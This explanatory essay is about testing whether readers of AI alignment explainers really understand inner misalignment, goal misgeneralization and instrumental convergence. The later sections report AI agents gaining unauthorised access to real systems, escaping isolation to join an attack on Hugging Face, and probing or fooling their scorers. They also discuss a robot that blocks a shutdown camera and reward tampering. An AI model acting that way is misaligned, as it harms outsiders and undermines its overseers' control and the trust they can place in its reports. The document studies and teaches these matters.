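Ratings of understanding can behave in the same way. Suppose readers rate their understanding twice, averaging 4 out of 7 with the same spread each time, and the two ratings correlate at 0.7. Readers who first gave themselves a 6 will average 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4 the second time, even if they did nothing in between. But those who first gave themselves a 2 will rise to an average of 2.6, and the whole group's average will stay at 4. The objection is therefore serious if a course organiser asks only the most confident members to explain an idea, but much weaker if everyone explains and the group's average falls.

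Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, add that regression to the mean is a property of some pairs of measurements, not a cause of anything. With certain distributions, extreme values move further from the mean instead. The simplest way to find out whether it affects a given set of ratings is to have a random half of the readers write about something unrelated, instead of explaining the idea, before they rate themselves again. If ratings fall by 0.6 among those who explained the idea and by 0.2 among the others, explaining it accounts for 0.4 of the drop.

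Predicted scores can mislead in a similar way if we sort readers by their test scores and look at how overconfident the worst quarter were. Some of those readers will be there because they guessed unluckily, which makes a sensible prediction look inflated. Shiffrin and colleagues make a related point about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that non-experts overestimate their own skills. They write that part of the effect is regression to the mean, though researchers disagree about how much. The gaps of 3.0 and 0.7 in the invented example avoid this problem because they are averages over everyone who read each text.

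### Illusion by what standard?

If every explanation leaves something out, everyone's understanding is incomplete, and it isn't clear when incomplete understanding counts as an illusion. Psychologists argued about this in 2026. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil had claimed that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, even about linear regression, the method of fitting the best straight line to data.

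One disputed case is a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. A school weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year, and neither the boys' average nor the girls' average has changed. One statistician concludes that nothing happened. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys gained more. Shiffrin and colleagues side with the first statistician and attribute the second's result to regression to the mean. Kellen and Spektor reply that both are right because they are answering different questions, one about the groups as they are and the other about boys and girls who start at the same weight. They also complain that Shiffrin and colleagues never distinguish having an illusion from simply being wrong.

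In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) object to judging understanding against a complete causal account, a standard they argue no scientist could meet. They would ask instead whether someone's understanding is adequate for a stated purpose. Haaf and colleagues note that a researcher can use statistical software properly without being able to write it, as long as they know its assumptions and limits. Heck would keep the word "illusion" for narrower cases, such as people who ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how limited their explanation is.

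These objections are strong against asking readers "do you understand inner misalignment?" and then marking them down for whatever they leave out. They are much weaker against asking readers to predict their score. A reader who has seen a sample question and predicted "eight out of ten" is judged against their own forecast for a particular task, so nobody needs to define complete understanding. Heck's narrower use also makes the questions about how well established each claim is more important than they might seem, because they directly test whether readers know the limits of what they have learned.

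Which task the test should set is still an open question. A voter and someone applying for a research job need different things from the same explainer, so a fair test for one could be irrelevant to the other. Whoever writes the test has to choose the task first and tell readers what it is. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the reader and the test writer had different purposes in mind.

### What anyone has measured among alignment readers

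There appears to be no published controlled test of whether readers of alignment explainers understand as much as they think. Several studies and courses have collected part of the evidence such a test would need, most often people's self-ratings.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, of whom 111 responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence" on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", but they didn't have to define or use any of the terms.

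In Field's table, 21% of AI experts said they knew instrumental convergence "well" or "fairly well", but Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. The table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it, while the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Quoting the abstract therefore makes AI experts sound less familiar with the term than they said they were.

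The corrected figure still doesn't measure understanding, because people may know the idea by another name or recognize the term without knowing the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term for one argument that supports this view.

Field also found that people less familiar with the terms worried less about AI, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, knew the terms better and worried more, which could explain some of the correlation. People who already worry about AI may also read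 more about it.

The survey came close to being the missing experiment. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents then rated how convincing the reading was and rated their beliefs again. The readings made no clear difference to those beliefs. The same design would have tested understanding if respondents had also worked through ten new cases and predicted their score. In an earlier pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, about 28 machine learning researchers rated eight introductory readings and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. They tended to prefer technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, but nobody tested what they had learned.

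The nearest thing to a test of understanding comes from BlueDot's *Alignment participant user interviews*. BlueDot asked people on its June 2024 alignment course to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave a vague but correct outline: people rate the answers, and the model learns to give more of the kind they rate highly, which can lead to flattery or deception. Few could say how the ratings get into the model. BlueDot was looking for four steps:

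1. People compare answers to the same prompt.
2. Many such comparisons give each answer a score.
3. A second model learns to predict those scores.
4. Training pushes the original model towards answers that the second model scores highly, often with a penalty for changing it too much.

Knowing what a method does without knowing how it works fits the research on zippers and staplers. BlueDot didn't report how well people had expected to do, though, so this isn't evidence of an illusion. Some did say that discussing the material had made them realise they understood it less well than they had thought, which describes the illusion as they remembered it afterwards. The interviews covered only people who had finished the taught part of the course, because nobody who had dropped out replied. Dropouts may have felt more lost or been less overconfident.

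Changes in self-ratings are hard to interpret even when they are large. ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, reports that participants in its eighth round rated their competence in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at 3.7 on average at the start and 6.4 at the end. It also reports that, after the sixth round, some participants warned that their ratings might understate what they had learned, because they had become more aware of what they didn't know. If they were right, a course could teach people a lot and barely change their ratings.

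Lens Academy's *Superintelligence risk education that scales* criticises most AI safety education for measuring whether people have read or watched something, and promises to measure whether they can explain an idea and apply it in a new context. The course's first group had 20 students, and the announcement gives no results. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant in a later six-week programme describes recalling each chapter from memory and answering questions that the platform graded against written criteria. Asking students to predict their scores on those questions would take each of them a few seconds.

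A proper study could use the procedure above with an easy and a dense version of one explainer. Alignment researchers would check that both versions make the same claims, then take the test themselves. Any question they disagreed about would need to be removed or reworded to specify which definition it uses. Readers would answer in private and take a second set of new cases some weeks later. If the two groups' gaps differed by as much as the invented 2.3 cases, about 20 readers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference of half a case would require about 400 in each group, more than any of these courses or surveys had.

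## Testing a reader on inner misalignment

A fair test of inner misalignment has to state its definition, because alignment researchers use at least two. The stricter one is the original. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, build it up in steps:

1. The score that developers train a system on is the base objective.
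2. Training sometimes produces a mesa-optimizer, which does its own searching, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best.
3. The mesa-objective is whatever the system uses to rank its plans. Nobody wrote it down. It survived training because it led to good scores on the training examples.
4. If the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, the system is inner misaligned.

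Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that learns to reach red things will earn the same reward as one that learns to reach doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that learned to reach red things will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

If we assume that the system always finds the best behaviour for its own objective, the whole arrangement fits in two lines:

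θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the system's internal numbers and π for a policy, or rule for choosing actions. The first line selects the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. It does not directly compare the base objective with the mesa-objective, so any mesa-objective that produces the same behaviour in training scores equally well.

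On this definition, behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself does no searching. In an interview with Hubinger on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that training mostly selects for behaviour and that people understand little about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed with both points but still defined the idea by internal structure, because a model that plans and a model that follows rules of thumb can behave identically in training and then differ in a new situation. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, which act on the model's internal structure.

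### What the short versions leave out

Popular explainers often introduce inner misalignment through evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people want food, sex and company, and many use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy too, though they write in a footnote that they don't expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". Their version also mentions plants, which shorter versions tend to omit. Evolution shaped both plants and people, but only people are like mesa-optimizers, because they make plans, while plants only carry out responses that evolution has already selected. The Irish elk in the forum explainers is a doubtful example because an elk doesn't grow antlers by planning. Even the contraception example is disputed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that inner misalignment must already appear under training conditions,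 and our ancestors evolved without contraception.

A commenter in the forum thread *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives another short version that is easy to remember but wrong: outer alignment is getting the AI to know what we want, and inner alignment is getting it to care. Outer alignment is about whether the developers trained the AI on the right score. As another commenter replied, any sufficiently powerful AI will know what we want. It could know this even if the developers chose the wrong score.

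The summary "It behaves well in training and badly after deployment" leaves out systems that never stop training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that learned continuously, with no separate deployment phase. It earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping more always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost every tree and earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

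### The looser definition, and where the two disagree

Shah and colleagues say a system's goal misgeneralizes when, in a new situation, the system has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves as some other goal would require instead. This definition doesn't require any internal search. They treat goal misgeneralization as the same thing as inner misalignment, and they count mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective as one type of it.

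Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than one acting at random, even though it observed the penalties at every step. It still avoided obstacles well. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal.

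Following the bad guide is inner misalignment under the looser definition. Under the stricter one, we can't tell until we know how the agent chooses its moves. If it compares possible routes by how close they keep it to its partner, it may be an inner misaligned mesa-optimizer. If it has only learned a reflex to stay near the partner, it isn't a mesa-optimizer, so it can't be inner misaligned.

The two definitions can also conflict in the opposite direction. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that plans how to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in a home where all the dust is on the floor, but it would also vacuum up the soil from a potted plant. The robot is misaligned from the start under the stricter definition, but under the looser one nothing has gone wrong until it meets a plant.

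Specialists run into these differences too. The thread on the confusion describes a case in which developers reward an AI for answering questions correctly, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. The reward may have been wrong, since a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this. But the reward seems right for the narrow job of answering questions, so perhaps the AI generalized badly from it. The proposed solution is to decide beforehand which problems the reward should prevent and which the training process should prevent.

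Further down, one commenter claims that inner misalignment is "basically not a thing" in practice, and another replies with an explainer by DeepMind (2022) on goal misgeneralization. They may not disagree about any fact. The first commenter's argument was against scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals, while the agent in the explainer follows the wrong guide without hiding anything.

Hubinger now sometimes uses the term more loosely as well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he glosses inner alignment as making sure that models "don't generalize in misaligned ways", without mentioning mesa-optimizers. Technical papers also use the related terms differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes goal misgeneralization to underspecification, meaning that several goals fit the training data. *Superintelligent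 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names underspecification as a common cause of the opposite problem, a badly specified goal, and says only that goal misgeneralization is "related to" inner misalignment. A reader who relies on the word "underspecified" to tell the two problems apart will therefore get different answers from different papers.

### Two questions and a quiz

Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* consists of 75 minutes of talks and exercises, and one of its stated topics is the difference between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Besides an exercise on subgoals, Shah and Krakovna, in *AGI safety course workbook*, set a quiz in which readers classify failures by asking two questions:

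| Type of failure | Was the training feedback wrong? | Does the system act competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

Neither question is about internal search, so the quiz tests the looser definition. The question about competence matters because incompetence and a wrong goal have different remedies. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, a system that plans badly because it predicts the world badly will improve with better predictions. If it is planning towards the wrong goal, better predictions may only make it more effective at reaching that goal.

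The quiz has four items, and the options for each are the three types and "it depends". The workbook doesn't print the answers, but the original reports contain most of the facts needed to work them out.

In the Atari game Qbert, the player jumps on cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. The quiz describes an "evolutionary agent" that learned to lure an enemy off a cliff repeatedly, because each kill earned enough points for an extra life. This is specification gaming if training rewarded points, which the item implies but doesn't state. *Back to Basics* (2018) confirms that it did: the training method tried 798 random variations of the agent at a time, ranked them by game score and moved the agent towards the best ones. Readers who learned about inner misalignment from the evolution analogy may mistake the word "evolutionary" for a sign of it, but here the word only names the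 training method. The researchers were comparing methods by score, so the loop was a success by their measure. It counts as a failure only because the quiz gives the agent a different goal, changing the colour of the cubes.

The Lego item is also specification gaming. A robot arm is supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depends on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flips the block over instead. An explainer by DeepMind (2020) uses the same case to show why that reward is a bad specification. The workbook credits a 2018 bug report, but *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) had already described such a flip and traced it to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. The item states the reward, so the reader needs no other facts to classify it. The slogan "inner misalignment means pursuing a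 proxy" is misleading here because the height of the bottom face is a proxy for stacking, but the designers put that proxy into the reward.

The item on odd tokens is about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Language models process text in chunks known as tokens. Asked to repeat certain strange ones, GPT-3 returned something else. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, collected replies that ranged from "I can't hear you" to insults and "You are a banana." The likely cause is that these tokens hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model never learned to handle them. No single goal explains such a mixture, which makes it capability misgeneralization. A reader who knows only that inner misalignment means going wrong in new situations will get this one wrong. If every reply had been a polite refusal, though, "it depends" would be a reasonable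 answer, because the model might have learned to avoid unfamiliar strings, and the reader would need to know how people had rated refusals in training. (The workbook calls the tokens "adversarially generated", but Rumbelow and Watkins came across them while sorting the model's vocabulary into clusters.)

For the remaining item, "it depends" is the correct answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, honest and harmless, yet it gave detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house. Readers may assume that the feedback matched the stated aim and conclude that the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI told the people labelling the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and reversed that order only for the final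 evaluations. If the labellers favoured detailed answers to harmful requests, the feedback was wrong and this is specification gaming. If they hardly ever saw such requests, the model may have learned "give an informative answer" from harmless ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues discussed a similar reply, about stealing from a grocery store, and decided that the case was unclear after one of InstructGPT's creators guessed that labellers had been inconsistent.

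None of the items is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, so a reader could get full marks without recognising one. The test also has only four items, so someone guessing at random will get at least three right about 5% of the time.

A good addition to the test would be an experiment in which Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The model could do the arithmetic, since it correctly gave 8 once the user answered "6", so its reply only looks like a capability failure. The sample dialogues were correct, but they also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering", and the model followed that rule.

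The quiz also has no option for "both", so a reader can be only half right about a case that combines specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes models trained in environments that rewarded minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally, those models went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. This involves specification gaming because the training feedback was wrong, and goal misgeneralization because the models carried what they had learned into a new situation.

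### A case the explainers don't cover

Readers may already have seen the quiz items in an explainer, but they are less likely to have seen anyone classify the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During four security exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

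The question about competence is easier to answer. The models worked for many hours and made real progress, so they were competently pursuing a goal, which was the exercise itself. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, so the popular picture of an AI that develops secret aims would mislead a reader. The evaluators presumably wanted the models to solve the exercise without harming anyone outside it, but the models pursued it in ways that harmed outsiders.

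Whether the training feedback was wrong is much harder to say, and three findings could each point to a different label:

| What investigators might find | Classification it would support |
|---|---|
| Training had rewarded models for finishing tasks by reckless means | Specification gaming |
| Training had rewarded only acceptable conduct, but never in an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality | Goal misgeneralization |
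| The models honestly mistook real systems for simulated ones and would have stopped had they known | A mistaken belief, closer to a capability failure |

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but didn't become more common as they went on, which Anthropic takes to mean that its training environments don't directly encourage it. This is some evidence against specification gaming as the cause of the biased reasoning, but not of the recklessness. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to find and remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which could be because the earlier feedback had left gaps or because good feedback made up for bad.

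The evidence on whether the models made honest mistakes differs between incidents. One model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made this model much less likely to go ahead. A careful reader might therefore put the incidents in different categories.

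The stricter definition also requires that the models were searching for plans that served an objective other than the one Anthropic had trained them on. Anthropic examined the models' internal activity, but mainly for signs that it didn't match what the models wrote. It found only weak signs, which don't settle whether the models were searching for such plans.

### What a wrong answer shows

A reader who calls the Lego flip inner misalignment is mistaken under either definition, because the item states the reward and the reward was wrong. If the reader also expected to score well, the mistake is evidence of the illusion. A reader might also deny that the agent that followed the wrong guide is inner misaligned, because nobody has shown that it searches. That answer is correct by the original definition, so marking it wrong would mistake a difference in vocabulary for a lack of understanding.

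In the InstructGPT and Anthropic cases, a confident label is the wrong answer, because it suggests that the reader doesn't know which facts the label depends on. But readers can also easily learn to say "it depends" without understanding why, so that answer should earn marks only if they name a missing fact and say how the label depends on it.

The disagreements among specialists show that the term "inner misalignment" is ambiguous, but the distinction behind it is still useful. Everyone can agree that an agent heading for red objects instead of doors has gone wrong in a different way from one that flips a block because its reward measured the wrong face. Asking whether the training feedback was wrong raises a bigger difficulty. The question works well for a game with one score, but developers train current models on the judgements of many people and the results of many automated tasks, and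 this feedback can be right in some places and wrong in others. InstructGPT's labellers may not even have agreed with each other about the same kind of request. A reader who says that the question may have no single answer for such a model has understood the concept better than one who picks a label.

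## Testing a reader on instrumental convergence

Readers can disagree about inner misalignment because they learned different definitions of it. With instrumental convergence, they are more likely to remember the argument's conclusion and forget its conditions. The slogan version is that an AI will try to survive and gain resources whatever its goal is. A good test is to ask the reader when that would be false.

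### The argument, premise by premise

In a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off, and would resist. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources, and would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In his argument, the chess goal produces all of this without anyone giving the robot a wish to live.

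The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general version its name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists five things that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek: survival, keeping their final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
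2. Each of the five things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. Getting these things is worth what it costs, compared with whatever else the agent could do.
5. So the agent will probably pursue them.

Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis goes straight from the second step to the last with the word "implying". It describes the agents as intelligent, but what they would give up to pursue an instrumental goal comes up only in the surrounding discussion, which a reader of a short explainer won't see.

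That discussion includes many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives after its competitors have taken all the resources may have nothing left to gain. In one of Omohundro's exceptions, an agent might deliberately add a desire for revenge to its goals, and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. Bostrom and Omohundro described these exceptions when they proposed the thesis, but readers who know only the slogan may take them for refutations.

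"Drive", Omohundro's word for these tendencies, can also mislead. Bostrom points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, because not filing would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. It is therefore useful to ask readers whether the chess robot is afraid of being unplugged. Those who say yes have attributed a human feeling to the robot, when the argument requires only a calculation.

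### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power, technology or resources would be useful for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's statement combines the two. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own intelligence first, because that would delay the milk.

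Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and credits it to Gallow. Philosophers still dispute how much of the thesis is correct, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent doesn't need to preserve its goals. But readers can learn to distinguish the two claims without settling these disputes.

A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would find resources so easy to get that the difference hardly matters. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks of getting resources will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer to the claim that the drawbacks always shrink as intelligence grows, but a weaker one to Bostrom's main case, a superintelligence with no rivals and the technology to build a self-replicating space probe.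 By building one probe, such an agent could eventually collect the resources of many star systems, so even a slight use for them might justify the effort. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways of getting resources may often find them not worth pursuing. Most systems in explainers' examples are agents of this kind.

Gallow notes that the verb "incentivise" is ambiguous. It can mean that seeking power would be useful for a goal, or that an agent with that goal would seek power. Matuschak's *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* is a set of flashcards for remembering that paper, and it includes a fill-in-the-blank card on instrumental convergence. The answer is that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, and the card adds that many goals "incentivize" power-seeking. A reader could repeatedly get this card right without asking whether a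 particular agent would seek power.

### A planner that scores every plan

The first exercise in Shah and Krakovna's workbook asks more of readers. It starts from a very simple program:

1. List every possible plan.
2. Predict the consequences of each one.
3. Score those consequences with a metric.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

The workbook applies this to a toy world by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The designers want a robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives a point for every box. As a precaution, they have installed a security camera that shuts the robot down once it detects a box going in. The best-scoring plan is to block the camera's view with a box and then push in the others. The program uses no machine learning, and its metric doesn't include cameras or shutdown. The plan starts with blocking the camera only because plans that skip this step score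 lower.

Readers then design their own example, with an environment, an intended task and a wrong goal that together produce an instrumental subgoal. The workbook suggests six subgoals, including staying in operation, gaining resources and tricking people into thinking the system is helping them. It also suggests a setting in which a chatbot or recommender plans how to get clicks or likes.

The following answer would deserve full marks. A recommender is supposed to suggest articles that readers find useful, but it is scored on the number of clicks over the next year. If enough people complain, the company replaces it. The highest-scoring plan therefore includes never recommending the page that explains how to complain. A grader can check this answer by removing the rule about replacement. If hiding the page no longer raises the score, hiding it was a means to more clicks. An answer that gave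 the recommender a point for each day it stayed online would fail this check, because staying online would be part of the recommender's goal.

But a perfect answer to this exercise shows only half of the idea, that one subgoal serves one wrong goal. The other half is that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. To test this, the reader has to keep the environment fixed, change the goal and see whether the subgoal is still there.

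### The delivery robot

A reader can work through a small example with pencil and paper. A delivery robot has fuel for 3 moves. It can refuel before it sets off, which takes 1 move and leaves it with fuel for 10. It scores 1 if it reaches its destination within 12 moves and 0 otherwise.

Its destination may be 2, 5 or 8 moves away. It can drive straight to the nearest one. For the other two it would run out on the way, but if it refuels it arrives after 6 or 9 moves. So it needs to refuel for two of the three goals, although the metric doesn't mention fuel. Changing one number or set of numbers at a time gives different results:

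| Destinations | Starting fuel | Moves allowed | Goals that require refuelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 12 | Two of three |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 12 | None |
| 2, 5, 8 | 8 | 12 | None |
| 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 5 | None; 5 and 8 are out of reach either way |

The robot needs to refuel exactly when

f < d ≤ min(F, T − 1)

where d is the distance, f the starting fuel, F the fuel after refuelling and T the number of moves allowed. In the original case that means distances from 4 to 10. With only 5 moves allowed, it means a distance of 4 and nothing else.

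A reader who knows only the slogan will say that the robot refuels in every row, missing that the answer depends on which goals are possible, what the robot already has and how much time it can spend. Also, needing to refuel for two of the three goals doesn't mean there is a two-in-three chance that the robot will need to refuel, because the goals may not be equally likely. If nine in ten deliveries go to the nearest destination, the robot needs to refuel for only one in ten.

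The last row also illustrates Gallow's distinction between having more of a resource and going to get it. A full tank would help the robot, because if it started with fuel for 10, it would reach the destination at distance 5 in exactly 5 moves. But refuelling uses up a move, so the robot would need 6, and going to get the fuel would not help.

A reader who has learned to say "it depends" can still rule out refuelling too quickly. Suppose each move has a 10% chance of burning two units of fuel instead of one. With destinations at 1, 2 and 3 and 12 moves allowed, a robot that sets off at once for the farthest has a 0.9³ chance of arriving, or about 73%. For the middle one, its chance is 99%. Refuelling raises both to 100%, and since the metric doesn't penalise using spare moves, the planner refuels even for the middle destination, where it gains only one percentage point. Bostrom makes the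 same point about an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. If acquiring extra resources has no downside for the AI, it could go on acquiring them forever to check that there are 32.

A quiz based on the table needs more cases in which the robot has to refuel, because the answer is yes for only two of the table's twelve combinations of row and destination. Readers who always say yes would get 2 out of 12, but readers who have learned the opposite slogan, that AIs never need more resources than they have, would always say no and get 10. The destination at distance 4 with 5 moves allowed is a good addition because it is so close to the cases where refuelling is useless.

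### A real case: agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why they joined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR. They used an AI system to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the program that scored them, and judged that about 60 were mainly motivated by wanting to understand that program. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

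A newcomer might well call this instrumental convergence. The exercises didn't ask the agents to study the scorer, yet agents with different exercises made that a subgoal. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve honestly, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer, which required knowing how it worked. They also looked for passwords and internet access, which would be useful for almost any exercise. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check that worried them most, and they could have passed with an answer they already had. That doesn't count against this reading, because a planner acts on what it predicts, and the agents had read a paper that described such a check.

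The other possibility is a trained habit. If finding out about scorers often earned reward in training, a model might learn to do it without working out whether it would help. Some of the evidence fits this better. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would serve their objective and simply hoped to find something interesting. Some even risked failing their own exercise, or ended it early, to get information for the others. That is strange for an agent whose goal is its own score, though several of those agents thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. A fair answer has to name the goal before explaining the behaviour, because a reader who can choose a new goal after each surprise, such as the success of the group, can make any behaviour look instrumental.

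Readers of the report split in much the same way. In the forum discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter thought the agents were reasoning backwards from the mundane goal of passing a task. Another blamed the tasks themselves, since an estimated 30–40% were impossible and impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating. The second explanation fits either reading. An agent that can't pass honestly has more reason to study the scorer, but training could also have taught it to study the scorer whenever it gets stuck.

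The agents' own explanations can't settle the matter, since a model could produce a sensible reason for something it would have done anyway. Experiments that change whether the information is useful would be more informative:

| Experiment | If studying the scorer is an instrumental subgoal | If it is a trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a solvable exercise and print the full scoring rules in the instructions | It has little reason to look further | It may keep looking |
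| Make the information useful but put it somewhere unlike anything in training | It works out that it should look there | It may not look |
| Retrain the model without the episodes in which studying a scorer earned reward | It still looks when that would help | It looks much less |

No single row would settle which reading is right. A model might not believe the printed rules, for instance, and retraining could change its ability to plan as well as its habits. Both readings can also be partly right, because a habit may start as something that helped in training and continue where it doesn't help.

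Investigators would need a lot of access to run these tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar behaviour and see what happens when parts of that data are removed. Wijk and colleagues had none of this access. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They do mention OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which is similar behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was rewarded.

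Even proof that the agents were planning would be weak support for the thesis. Most of them were copies of one model, and they had the same kind of exercise and apparently the same aim of passing it, so it isn't surprising that they sought the same information. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different final goals, and evidence for it would have to come from agents like that.

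## Telling a proposed idea from an established result

There is a theorem about instrumental convergence, but it covers much less than the thesis does. Because of it, some readers of explainers think that mathematicians have already proved the thesis and that it needs no evidence from AI agents. Someone can follow every step of the informal argument and still be wrong about how well established the thesis is, so readers' knowledge of that needs a separate test.

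### Five kinds of claim

Nearly every claim in an alignment explainer belongs to one of five classes, and each class has a question that helps readers identify its claims.

| Class | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Would someone who denied it only be using a word differently? | A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does its own searching |
| Theorem under stated assumptions | Does it follow from a list of assumptions, with no further evidence? | The delivery robot needs to refuel exactly when f < d ≤ min(F, T − 1) |
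| Experimental finding in named systems | Which system did someone observe, and what did it do? | A simulated agent kept following a guide that went the wrong way |
| Argument with disputed premises | Which step could an informed person reject? | Capable AI systems will resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with their goals |
| Forecast | What would have to happen, and by when, for it to be wrong? | By 2070, companies will be able to afford to build powerful AI agents |

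Sentences and arguments often combine several claims, so the first step is to split them up. Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe is a good one to practise on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises, which concern the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
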